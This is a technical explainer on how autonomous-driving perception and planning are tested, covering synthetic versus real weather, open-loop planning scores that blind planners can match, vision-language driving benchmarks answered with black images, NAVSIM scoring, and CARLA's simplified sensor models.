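BEVFormer's mAP is higher in real rain than in sunshine, but artificial rain cuts it by 40%. The detector had trained on real rainy scenes, which may explain why its mAP didn't drop in them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the gap between real and artificial rain for camera detectors, but argue that the benchmark is still valid because the detectors rank in roughly the same order. That supports using artificial rain to choose between detectors, but not to predict how much mAP a detector will lose in real rain.

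Scores on artificially damaged photographs don't always rank models reliably. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested camera models that assign a class to every pixel. They trained the models on clear street photographs and scored each one on artificially damaged photographs and on real ones taken in bad conditions. They calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed across models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

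| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All real conditions | 0.759 |

A correlation of 0.349 means that performance in artificial fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog. Performance in artificial frost was a better predictor. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that average performance over many corruptions is a reliable stand-in for performance in real conditions, but a claim about driving in fog needs data recorded in real fog. They tested models that label pixels, so the figures may differ for object detectors.

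Artificial snow agreed well with real snow for cameras, but the same can't be assumed for lidar. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five lidar detectors on real snow from Michigan and from CADC, a Canadian winter dataset. They sorted the frames by the number of lidar points that came from falling snow, and in both datasets the detectors found cars more accurately as snowfall increased.

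To find out why, Yang and Bos deleted the snowflake points and scored the frames again. On the Michigan data this raised average precision by a mean of 6.7%, so the flakes did harm detection, but the scores still rose with snowfall. Cars in the heavy-snow frames had more lidar points on them. Yang and Bos suspect that snow lying on a car makes it larger and makes its shiny surfaces scatter light back to the sensor more evenly. They haven't tested this directly, and they studied only cars. They compared light snow with heavy snow, so the result doesn't show that lidar works better in snow than in clear weather.

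Most snow programs add flakes in the air and leave the cars clean, so they may overstate how much heavy snow hurts lidar detection of cars. They also leave out effects that make detection harder, such as the frozen sensors, water droplets and cars hidden under snow listed in *S2R-Bench* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *S2R-Bench* contains real snow, fog and glare recorded around Beijing, along with clear-weather recordings altered by existing corruption programs. Both were recorded with the same sensors, so testers can compare them. The set is small, with 1,604 fog frames that amount to about 24 sequences of 20 seconds. Fog added to simulated streets also needs to be compared with real fog, and *FogDrive* (2026), a CARLA-based dataset with three fog densities, advises users to confirm results on real measurements.

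### Testing on another dataset

A detector trained on one city's cars, sensors and streets may do badly elsewhere, and a tester can measure this by training it on one dataset and scoring it on another. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) reports that PV-RCNN performed very poorly on CADC's real snow after training on 4,000 clear frames from KITTI or nuScenes. Replacing half of those frames with real snow frames from CADC raised the score sharply for every class.

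Snow may not be the only cause, because CADC also comes from a different country and sensor, and the added frames also trained the detector on those differences. Yang and Bos raise the same objection to an earlier study, which found that vehicle detection dropped by up to 50% in heavy snow. That study combined four datasets recorded with different lidars, so some of the drop may come from the sensors.

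Differences in object size can turn a correct detection into a miss. Suppose a detector has learned from European recordings that a car is 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high. It detects an American car that is 4.8 metres long, 1.9 wide and 1.7 high, and centres its box exactly on the car. The smaller box fills only 60% of the larger one, which is below KITTI's 70% threshold, so the detection counts as both a miss and a false detection. Under the nuScenes centre-distance rule, the same box is a perfect match. The detection would give a planner the car's correct position but underestimate the space it takes up.

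A detector learns to recognize cars from the pattern of lidar points they return. KITTI's lidar has 64 beams and CADC's has 32, so a car at the same distance returns fewer points in CADC. Yang and Bos therefore retrained their detectors on half of CADC before testing them on the other half.

Datasets also differ in their labelling rules. TruckDrive, a highway dataset described below, scores animals in the same class as people, and wheelchairs in the same class as bicycles. The nuScenes score leaves out animals and wheelchairs, so a detector trained for it may ignore a deer and lose recall on the "people" class in TruckDrive.

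A few extra runs can separate these causes:

| Possible cause | Extra run | Sign that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Object size | Score by centre distance as well as overlap | The centre-distance score falls much less |
| Lidar pattern | Delete beams from the original test scenes to match the new sensor | The score also falls on the original streets |
| Labelling rules | Score only the classes that both datasets define alike | The score recovers |
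| Harder scenes | Train a second detector on the new dataset | It also scores low there |

If a large drop remains after these checks, the detector is probably failing to recognise objects that are visible in the data. The parts of the drop may not add up exactly, because a sparse lidar pattern also makes it harder to judge an object's size. Kong and colleagues deleted beams for their sensor test because differences in labels and collection methods make it hard to interpret a direct comparison between two datasets.

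Testing within one dataset keeps the sensors and labelling rules the same. Xie and colleagues trained FCOS3D, a camera detector, only on daytime scenes from nuScenes. Its nuScenes detection score (NDS) was 38.7 by day and 8.5 at night. A detector trained on dry scenes scored 38.5 in dry weather and 32.0 in rain. Adding artificially damaged images to the training data raised the night score to 12.5, still far below the daytime score. The improvement is some evidence that the artificial images resemble real conditions.

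Detectors can score lower at night for reasons other than darkness. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, CenterPoint's mAP was 56.7 by day and 31.0 at night, although it uses lidar, which provides its own light, and had trained on both day and night data. The night scenes probably contain a different mix of objects, with very few examples of some classes. A tester can use the lidar result as a rough guide to how much of a camera detector's drop comes from the scenes rather than the darkness.

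### Rare and unknown objects

Rare objects, often called the long tail, cause two problems. The training data may contain few examples of a class, as with construction vehicles in nuScenes, or an object may belong to none of the detector's classes. A standard detector has a fixed list of classes and learns to treat everything else as background, so it may miss a mattress on the road. Open-set detection means finding objects whose classes the detector was not trained on.

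A tester can measure recall on rare objects by choosing labelled objects that the detector never trained on, such as debris, and counting how many it detects, whatever class it assigns them. The test has to use the same confidence threshold as the car, because at a low enough threshold a detector will report something almost everywhere. Precision is harder to measure, because a correct box on an unlabelled plastic bag counts as a false detection.

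*TruckDrive*, by Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, provides labels for such a test on highways. The team recorded 3,828 scenes, about 20 hours, from a lorry in eight US states, with lidars that reach up to 400 metres. Annotators labelled tyres, dead animals, branches and potholes, as well as cones and barrels. The team merged these into one scoring class called "road obstruction", so a good score on cones can hide missed tyres. The files keep the detailed labels, which a tester should use to score debris separately.

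Small debris is harder to detect at a distance. Each of the dataset's long-range lidars has about 100 lines spread over 30 degrees vertically, which leaves gaps of roughly 50 centimetres between lines at 100 metres. A strip of tyre 20 centimetres high could fall between two lines. A car at motorway speed needs almost 100 metres to stop, so a tester should report recall on debris beyond that distance, and further out for a heavy lorry, which needs more room to stop.

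While TruckDrive covers a type of road, Motional's nuReasoning dataset targets unusual events. Kannan (2026) reports in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning* that the company used models and human reviewers to pick 20,000 clips, totaling 105 hours, from 10,000 hours of human driving. The clips show people stepping into the road unexpectedly, wrong-way drivers, construction zones, bad weather, debris and animals. Motional (2026) released the full set in September, with a search tool that sorts it by type of event, difficulty and place.

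The main labels in nuReasoning are 247,000 annotations that explain the scene and the right decision. In one clip, a car stops at a construction site at night because a small animal is crossing ahead. The annotation records this reason, without which the stop could look like confusion. The dataset's public challenge uses 1,000 private scenarios to score planned paths and answers to questions. A good result would be evidence about reasoning and planning, but only indirect evidence about how many animals the system detects.

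### Why a set of difficult cases gives no failure rate

Suppose a system fails 210 times in the 105 hours of nuReasoning clips, or twice an hour. Its failure rate over the whole 10,000-hour archive depends on the 9,895 hours that nobody picked:

| Failures in the other 9,895 hours | Total failures | Rate over the archive |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | about 220 | One per 45 hours |
| One per 10 hours | about 1,200 | One per 8 hours |

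The result on the difficult clips is the same in both cases. This problem also affects Waymo's long-tail dataset for end-to-end driving and any other set chosen for its difficulty.

The way people search an archive can also hide a detector's failures. If a model picks clips by recognising unusual objects, it will tend to skip clips where it misses the object. A detector built in a similar way may miss the same objects, so its score on the selected clips would be too high. Searching by other signals, such as a human driver braking hard, would find some of the skipped clips.

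To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs a random sample from the same archive as the difficult clips, labelled to the same standard. If the system doesn't fail in 100 randomly chosen hours, the rule of three supports an upper limit of about one failure per 33 hours. The limit is somewhat weaker if the hours come from only a few drives. The tester can then use the difficult clips to see which failures to look for.

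## Judging driving from recorded trips

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a planned path, so its developers need to score the path as well as the boxes it draws around objects. Many have used nuScenes for this, because its recordings show where the human driver went next. Comparing the planned path with the recorded one is an open-loop test. Several experiments have since shown that a model can score well on this test without using camera images.

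### Scoring a path against the human driver's

At each keyframe, the model plans the car's position at six moments over the next three seconds. Researchers then report two figures. The distance error, usually called the L2 error, is the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's. The collision rate is the share of plans in which a box the size of the car, placed at the planned positions, overlaps a labelled vehicle or pedestrian.

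nuScenes has no standard planning score, so teams wrote their own. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, list the differences between these versions. They include how teams average over time, which objects and frames they leave out, and how finely they divide the map when they check for collisions.

How a paper averages distance errors can matter more than which model it tests. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, report an error of 0.72 metres for the camera-based planner VAD-Base, while *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) reports 1.22 metres. The second paper gives errors of 0.54, 1.15 and 1.98 metres for one, two and three seconds. If those are the errors at those exact moments, the average over all six half-second positions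 is about 1.05 metres, close to the 1.06 that Li and colleagues give for three seconds. The two papers therefore probably measure the same planned paths but average the errors differently.

The collision rate can also include false collisions. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, checked the human driver's own path on the usual map grid of 0.5-metre squares. The check found collisions in about 2% of validation samples, although the real car hit nothing. With 0.6-metre squares the share was 3%. Planners' published collision rates are mostly below 1%, so the scoring code presumably leaves those samples out. Li and colleagues used 0.1-metre squares to reduce the problem.

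The models also receive a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. In the nuScenes tests this command comes from the recording. If the human driver moved more than 2 metres to one side within the next three seconds, the command is to turn that way, so the input contains part of the path the model is supposed to predict.

### A planner without cameras

Zhai and colleagues built a planner that uses no cameras or lidar. Its input is 21 numbers: the car's position and heading in four past frames, its current velocity and acceleration, and the turn command. A small network with two hidden layers converts these into a path. The planner's average distance error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD-Base, which uses six cameras and also receives the car's motion. VAD-Base had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but the difference is only two or three of the 4,819 samples.

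Zhai and colleagues also added the inputs one at a time. With past positions alone, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then velocity to 0.35 and the turn command to 0.29. They call the model an "impractical toy" and present it only as evidence about the test.

Li and colleagues objected that the past positions come from a human driver, whose recent path may reveal what he will do next. Their model, Ego-MLP, leaves out those positions and uses only the command and ego status (the car's own speed, acceleration and turning). They compared it with two camera planners under the same scoring rules and added a third measure, the share of plans that cross the edge of the road.

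| Planner | Images | Ego status in the planner | Distance error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | yes | no | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | yes | yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base | yes | no | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base | yes | yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP | no | yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at current speed | no | yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

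The camera planners match Ego-MLP on the first two measures only when they also receive ego status. Without it, both have a larger distance error than a rule that continues straight ahead. Camera input shows some benefit on the third measure, since both camera planners with ego status cross the road edge less often than Ego-MLP.

The main reason is that most of the driving in nuScenes is straight ahead. Li and colleagues found that the share is 73.9%, and Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, put it at about 75%. On a straight road with no surprises, the car's speed predicts its path over the next three seconds almost as well as a view of the street does.

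A model can score worse on recorded trips after it learns to see the road better. Li and colleagues trained a simple camera planner without ego status, and a second version that also learned to recognise the road layout. The second version's collision rate was lower on turns (0.78%, down from 2.25%) but higher on straight roads (0.91%, up from 0.40%). Turns make up only 13% of the evaluation data, so the overall rate rose from 0.59% to 0.89%, and a developer who looked only at the average would have discarded the model that was better on turns.

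A developer can also improve one figure while making another worse. UniAD has an optional last step that bends the planned path away from other road users. This step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the share of plans crossing the road edge rose from 1.72% to 7.83%.

### Blank images and a false speed

A planner given both camera images and ego status may still use the images. To test this, Li and colleagues corrupted one input of VAD-Base at a time. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) measures how well the model still detected objects.

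| Change to the input | NDS | Distance error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| Artificial snow in the images | 36.1 | 0.45 m | 0.32% |
| Blank images | 0.0 | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed halved | 45.5 | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Speed set to zero | 45.5 | 6.16 m | 7.98% |

With blank images the model detected nothing at all, yet its planned paths were only 9 centimetres worse on average.

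When the speed input was zero, the model's planned path kept the car almost where it was, even though the images showed a street going past. Its error averaged 8.48 metres over the six positions planned for the next three seconds, which is roughly the human driver's average distance from the starting point. That distance corresponds to a speed of about 17 km/h, close to the average in the recordings.

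Tang and colleagues repeated the speed test on their own copy of VAD. With speed set to zero, its error rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres, or by over 800%. They then tested a planner they had designed to keep ego status out of the part of the network that interprets the scene. Its error rose from 0.47 to 4.08 metres, or by about 770%. They describe this planner as much less dependent on speed, and its error with zero speed was smaller than VAD's, but its relative increase was almost as large.

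A car needs to know its speed to plan a path, and wheel sensors rarely report zero on a moving car, so sensitivity to speed isn't a fault in itself. The blank-image result is more damaging, because a planner that scores equally well without camera images gives no evidence about perception. A tester can run this check on any open-loop score in an afternoon.

The lack of cameras hurts driving in a closed-loop test. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports that the no-camera model of Zhai and colleagues has a driving score of 18.05 and completes no route successfully on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. On the same benchmark, Tang and colleagues measured a driving score of 44.35 for VAD, and 14.63 when they set its speed input to zero.

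### Driving questions answered without the picture

Tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have the same weakness. Some developers want to use these models to drive or to explain driving decisions, and several question sets draw their images from nuScenes. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) examined one of these sets, DriveLM, and found that "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about what the car itself would do next.

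DriveBench, a more balanced benchmark with 20,498 questions and answers, tests 12 models on clean, damaged and entirely black images. The table shows their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a given object is moving. Each question has three options, so guessing would give about 33%.

| | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 93.3% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
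| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |

GPT-4o did as well with black images as with clean ones. The question names the camera and the object's position in the image, which is enough for a fair guess, since a car in the middle of the front view is usually going ahead. The large version of Qwen2-VL fell below chance with black images, so it was using the clean ones. The two models differ by one point on clean images, so only the test with black images shows this difference in how they answer.

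Open questions make it harder to notice when a model isn't using the image. When another model graded answers to planning questions out of 100, GPT-4o scored 75.75 with clean images and 73.21 with black ones. Advice such as keeping a safe distance sounds right on almost any street. But when Xie and colleagues mentioned the image damage in the question, accuracy dropped for most models, partly because some replied that they couldn't answer from the image.

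All the tested models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may use images more, but the flaw in the benchmark would remain. Anyone who cites a score on driving questions as evidence of perception should also report the model's score when the images are replaced with black ones.

### Harder scenes and better measures

Few researchers still defend the distance error on its own. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that it provides limited evidence of safe driving. Defenders of open-loop tests argue that nuScenes is too easy and the measures too crude, but that both can be improved.

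*DriveE2E* (2025), a benchmark that transfers real traffic scenes into a simulator, supports the first half of this argument. Its scenes contain a wider range of manoeuvres than those in nuScenes. On these scenes, the no-camera model had the largest distance error and the worst closed-loop result, with a success rate of 1%. The benchmark's developers argue that open-loop scores are informative when the scenes are hard enough, but they still consider closed-loop tests essential.

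An engineer tuning one model can learn something from its open-loop error, but the score is much less useful for comparing models from different laboratories. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Waymo on models of one design trained with different amounts of data and computing power. Open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular curve within that family, but the relationship broke down across different designs.

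### How NAVSIM scores a path

The benchmark *NAVSIM* (2024) uses real images and lidar points from OpenScene, a collection of 120 hours of driving. The model sees a scene once and plans a path for the next four seconds, which it can't revise. A program then drives a simulated car along that path on a top-down map, updating its position ten times a second. Other road users move as they did in the recording, so they don't react to the car. The model's turn command comes from the route on the map instead of the path the human driver went on to take.

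The program scores the result with this formula:

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits a road user and is to blame, 0.5 if it hits one static object such as a traffic cone, and otherwise 1.
- **DAC** (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the road, and otherwise 1.
- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route as a share of what a strong rule-based planner could safely cover.
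- **TTC** (time to collision) is 0 if the car ever comes within 0.9 seconds of hitting something at its current speed and heading, and otherwise 1.
- **C** (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits, and otherwise 0.

A car that stays on the road, hits nothing, rides smoothly and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 92%. If it passes too close to a cyclist, it loses the five points for time to collision and scores 50%, and if it hits the cyclist, it scores 0.

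The program multiplies the terms for each scene and then averages over scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns that readers can't reconstruct the final score from the averaged columns in a paper. Suppose a car drives two scenes, causing a collision in one and leaving the road in the other. Both scenes score 0, so the average is 0, but the columns show 50% for NC and 50% for DAC, and multiplying those gives 25%.

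The developers also removed easy scenes. On the full dataset, a rule that kept the car's speed and heading constant scored 79%, against 91% for the human drivers. They dropped every scene where this rule scored above 80%, and every scene where the human scored below 80%, because a low human score usually indicated faulty labels. On the remaining scenes, the rule scored about 22% and the humans 95%.

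| Planner | Input besides ego status | NC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and heading | none | 68.0 | 20.6 |
| Ego status only | none | 93.0 | 65.6 |
| Latent TransFuser | cameras | 97.4 | 83.8 |
| TransFuser | cameras and lidar | 97.7 | 84.0 |
| UniAD | cameras | 97.8 | 83.4 |
| Human | | 100 | 94.8 |

Planners with cameras score about 18 points higher here than the blind model, which still gets 65.6. The blind model's collision sub-score is 93.0, less than 5 points behind the camera planners, so readers should compare a collision sub-score of 98 with 93, not with 0.

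The score barely measures some parts of perception. The program doesn't penalize the car when another vehicle hits it from behind, so a planner loses almost no points by ignoring what is behind it. TransFuser still scored 80.3 with a single front camera. The program also ignores traffic lights, because the recorded light states were unreliable.

The camera planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) scores 94.6 on this test, just below the human score of 94.8. The best planners now score so close together that the differences between them are poor evidence of better driving.

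### Eight planners on two benchmarks

Wang and colleagues asked whether open-loop scores predict results in CARLA. They collected published scores for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and found eight with complete data.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | NC | EP | Driving score in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
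| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ (rho), is 1 when two measures rank the planners in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite. The ρ between the NAVSIM score and the driving score was 0.90. Among the sub-scores, progress had the highest correlation, 0.83, and collision had the lowest, 0.45.

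The reported ρ between the nuScenes-style distance error and the driving score is −0.36. A good measure would have a ρ close to −1, because a smaller error should go with a higher driving score. The figure is based on only seven planners, most of them different, and on a stricter version of the driving score. Recalculating it from the published values gives about −0.14. In both cases, the distance error barely predicts how the planners rank.

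With eight planners, the uncertainty is large. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, so the two scores are probably related, though perhaps only moderately. The interval for the collision sub-score is −0.37 to 0.88, which is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. The data therefore don't show that progress predicts driving better than collision avoidance does.

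Another reason the figure for collisions is low is that all eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5, which is too close to rank them. Wang and colleagues found that progress multiplied by drivable area compliance (DAC), with collisions left out, gave the same 0.90. Among planners that rarely hit anything in four seconds, the score mostly ranks how confidently they drive, whereas a safety claim needs to emphasize avoiding collisions.

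SafeDrive is the clearest exception to the pattern, with the best collision sub-score of the eight but only the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to cautious driving, which CARLA penalises as too slow, but that explanation fits their data poorly. They say the version of the driving score in this table reports slow driving separately and doesn't deduct points for it. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which both beat it in CARLA.

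Repeated runs of one planner in CARLA can differ by about 5 points, more than the gap between some planners ranked next to each other in the table. Developers also normally train a planner separately for each benchmark, so the study compares planner designs rather than testing one trained system on both benchmarks. The result supports using NAVSIM to separate weak designs from strong ones before running computationally intensive simulations. It can't be used to predict how a particular car will drive, especially on a real road, because the closed-loop results come from a simulator.

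### Turning a recording into a simulator

Simulators rebuilt from recordings, such as NuRec, let the car leave the recorded path. The common way to rebuild a street in 2025 and 2026 is Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of small, soft-edged coloured blobs. Building a drivable scene takes four steps:

1. Engineers work out exactly where each camera was at every moment, by aligning successive lidar scans and then matching points between images.
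2. Software fills the scene with blobs and adjusts their position, size, colour and transparency until the view from each recorded camera position closely matches the recorded image.
3. It stores moving vehicles as separate groups of blobs, so that a tester can move them independently of the street.
4. During the test, a model of the vehicle converts the system's commands into a new position, and the software renders what the cameras would see from there.

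Neural rendering in the narrower sense trains a network to return the colour and density of any point in the scene, and is usually slower. Generative world models learn from large amounts of driving video and produce the next images from the previous ones and the car's movement, often without a stored three-dimensional scene. MagicDrive-V2 and Cosmos-Drive-Dreams, both from 2025, generate driving video of this kind. They can produce a street that nobody recorded, which helps with rare events, but a tester has to check that the objects in the images match the requested ones. If the tester asks for a pedestrian and the model draws a blurred post, a detector that correctly reports no pedestrian is scored as having missed one.

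*Cam2Sim* (2026) uses CARLA to simulate the driving and Gaussian splatting to produce the camera images. Its developers recorded a research car on a 450-metre residential street in Munich, with three bends and parked cars narrowing the lane, then rebuilt the road and parked cars in CARLA. They compared the real drive with plain CARLA images and with the splatted ones. This separates errors in the street's shape from errors in its appearance, though a single quiet street at 30 km/h is a narrow test. *FlowSim* (2026) avoids errors in appearance by running closed-loop tests without rendering images.

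Rendering a full drive is slow, because each image depends on the car's last movement. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, the basis of NAVSIM's second version, prepare the images in advance. The planner first plans four seconds from a real scene. It then plans again from rendered views around the place where the human driver ended up. The views lie every 0.5 metres to either side, up to 2 metres, and every 5 metres along the road. Each view counts according to its distance d from where the planner's own path ended:

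weight = e^(−d² / 0.2)

A view half a metre away gets 29% of the weight of one at the exact spot, and a view one metre away gets less than 1%. The program multiplies the weighted average by the first-stage score, so a planner needs to do well from the real view and also recover from small deviations. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (November 2026) still uses this scoring.

Cao and colleagues compared their two-stage score with closed-loop results for 83 planners in another simulator, nuPlan. The score accounted for 80% of the variation between planners, against 70% for a single-stage test. This supports the two-stage scoring, but nuPlan can't produce images, so all 83 planners received the true positions of every object. The comparison therefore provides no evidence that a camera detector responds to the rendered pedestrians as it would to real ones.

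### Where the rendered images stop being reliable

To check that, a tester can render each recorded frame from its original camera position and run the same detector on the real and rendered images. In this paired test, the tester should match detections object by object, because the totals can be equal even when the detector finds different objects. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in the real frames and 90 in the rendered ones. Recall is identical, but the detector may have found 84 in both, 6 only in the real frames and 6 only in the rendered ones, so the rendering changed the outcome for 12 pedestrians. The tester can compare this number with how often detections change between neighbouring real frames, when little in the scene has changed.

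Good agreement on the recorded path doesn't guarantee good agreement beside it. The software adjusted the blobs to look right from the recorded positions, and a blob at the wrong depth can still look right from there. If the software places a pedestrian 11 metres away when she was really 10 metres away, moving the camera 2 metres sideways makes her appear about 18 centimetres from where she should be. The recording also contains no data on surfaces that no camera saw, such as the far side of a parked van.

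A 2-metre move changes the viewing angle by about 22 degrees for a person 5 metres away, but by only 2 degrees for one 50 metres away. The images are therefore least reliable for close objects, including the people a car is about to pass, for whom a detection error has the worst consequences.

A tester can check a rendered view against a real image only if a car recorded that view. Where several cars or drives covered the same street, the tester can rebuild the scene from one drive and compare the rendered views with real images from another in the next lane. Parked cars and light change between drives, so the tester would have to limit the comparison to objects present in both. The method that Cao and colleagues adapted was designed to combine several drives through one place, but they used a single drive per scene to include more scenes.

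Rebuilt scenes are also easier than the original recordings because of how they are selected. Cao and colleagues removed scenes with water droplets on the lens or strong flare before reconstruction, and afterwards discarded scenes that looked poor. The rebuilt views reach only 2 metres to either side, so the tests don't cover a full lane change.

For every failure in a rebuilt scene, a tester should report how far the car was from the recorded path and how closely the detector's results on rebuilt and real images matched at that distance. If the detector misses a pedestrian when the car is 30 centimetres off the path, the detector is probably at fault, but at 3 metres the rebuilt image may show the pedestrian as a smear that no real camera would have recorded.

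## Running and scoring a perception test in CARLA

Images rebuilt from a recording are most reliable near the recording car's path. CARLA doesn't have this limit because its streets and vehicles are three-dimensional models, so a tester can put the camera anywhere. But its lidar and radar follow very simple rules under which some perception failures can't occur, so a tester has to know these rules before running a test.

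### Copying a real car's sensors

The first step is to give the simulated car the same sensors as the real one. CARLA's *Sensors reference* lists the settings, but the defaults are a poor guide to a real car's sensors. The default lidar range is 10 metres, so a detector that relies on it can't find a pedestrian 11 metres ahead.

For a camera, the game engine renders the scene and then adds effects such as grain, glare around bright lights, automatic exposure and lens flare. The default image is 800 pixels wide and covers 90 degrees, so a person 1.7 metres tall and 40 metres away is 17 pixels high. The same person would be 49 pixels high in an image 1,600 pixels wide that covers 70 degrees. Brightness can also differ between computers, because the default exposure setting is +0.75 on Linux and 0 on Windows, on a scale where each step of 1 doubles the brightness. The documentation lists no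 setting for water or dirt on the lens.

CARLA simulates a lidar by ray casting: for each laser pulse, the program follows a straight line from the sensor and records the point where the line first hits something. The default lidar has 32 beams over 40 degrees, like the one in nuScenes, but it sends only 56,000 pulses a second. At ten turns a second, each beam sends one pulse every 2 degrees of rotation. If a tester raises the range and changes nothing else, a person 40 metres away returns about four points in ten turns.

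A real lidar also measures how strong each echo is. In CARLA's *RayCastLidar.cpp*, the source code of the sensor, the strength depends only on the distance d in metres:

intensity = e^(−a × d)

CARLA's standard lidar model calculates the strength of an echo using only the distance to the object and an attenuation rate a, which is 0.004 by default. A black car and a reflective road sign at the same distance therefore return equally strong echoes in the simulator, but not in reality.

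The program also drops points to imitate losses. It skips 45% of pulses at random, whatever the distance. It keeps all remaining points with an intensity above 0.8, which by default are those within 56 metres. Below 0.8, the chance of losing a point rises steadily, to 40% at zero intensity.

| Situation | Intensity | Share of points kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, 10 m | 0.96 | 55% |
| Clear air, 100 m | 0.67 | 51% |
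| Fog with 50 m visibility, 40 m | 0.01 | 33% |

The fog row uses an attenuation rate of 0.12, which matches the thickest lidar fog in Dong and colleagues' benchmark. At that rate, CARLA still returns a third of the points. To imitate thick fog, the tester also has to raise the loss at zero intensity from 40% to 100%, which leaves about 0.6% of the points. CARLA still adds no false points from the fog itself. It takes the attenuation rate from the sensor's settings, so choosing foggy weather changes the camera images but not the lidar.

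In CARLA, all the points in one lidar measurement show the street at the same instant. If the simulator advances ten steps and the lidar makes ten turns a second, each full turn is free of the distortion that a moving car causes, so the test can't reproduce the motion-correction errors that Dong and colleagues tested. A tester can restore some of the distortion by running 100 steps a second, so that each turn combines ten instants. Noise in the measured distance is also zero by default, and the angles are always exact.

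The radar is simpler still. CARLA's *Radar.cpp* sends rays in random directions within a cone, 1,500 a second by default, and records the first object each one hits. It calculates the point's speed from the simulator's record of the object's velocity. The code doesn't model materials, noise or rays that bounce off a second surface, so passing a test with CARLA's radar is no evidence that a system can handle a real radar's false echoes.

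Two other common settings make the task easier than on a road. By default, CARLA's satellite positioning and motion sensors have no noise, so the driving system can locate the car exactly. Testers also often run CARLA in synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driving system before taking the next step, so a detector that takes 300 milliseconds per frame is not penalized for being slower than one that takes 30.

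On a real car, slow detection can cause dropped frames. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) explain that a system working at ten frames a second drops any frame that takes longer than 100 milliseconds to process. They altered nuScenes lidar scans to make two detectors report more objects, which added up to 11.5 milliseconds to the average processing time and raised the share of dropped frames by 9%. To test the effect of late detections in CARLA, the tester should measure the detector's delay on the car's own computer and delay its output in the simulator by that amount.

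### Choosing the street, the weather and the event

The tester takes the town, weather and events from the operational design domain in the claim. For the example claim about missed pedestrians in central Boston, the event could be a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van. Four car speeds, three distances, five pedestrian models and three sun positions give 180 versions. Running each three times makes 540 runs. Driving scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) averaged about 13 minutes each. At that rate, 540 runs would take almost five days on one machine. Short events take less time, but each new condition multiplies the number of runs.

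A grid like this covers only the situations the tester thought of. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, describe a way to look for others. They turn each moment of traffic into a graph whose points are road users and whose lines show who follows whom, who drives alongside and who is oncoming. A program then checks which standard situations appear in the graphs. They applied it to scenes from CARLA and from the recorded dataset Argoverse 2, so a tester could use it to list situations that occur in real traffic but not in the simulated test. The basic graph records lanes, distances and speeds, but the tester would have to add darkness and whether a van hides the pedestrian, which matter more to a detector.

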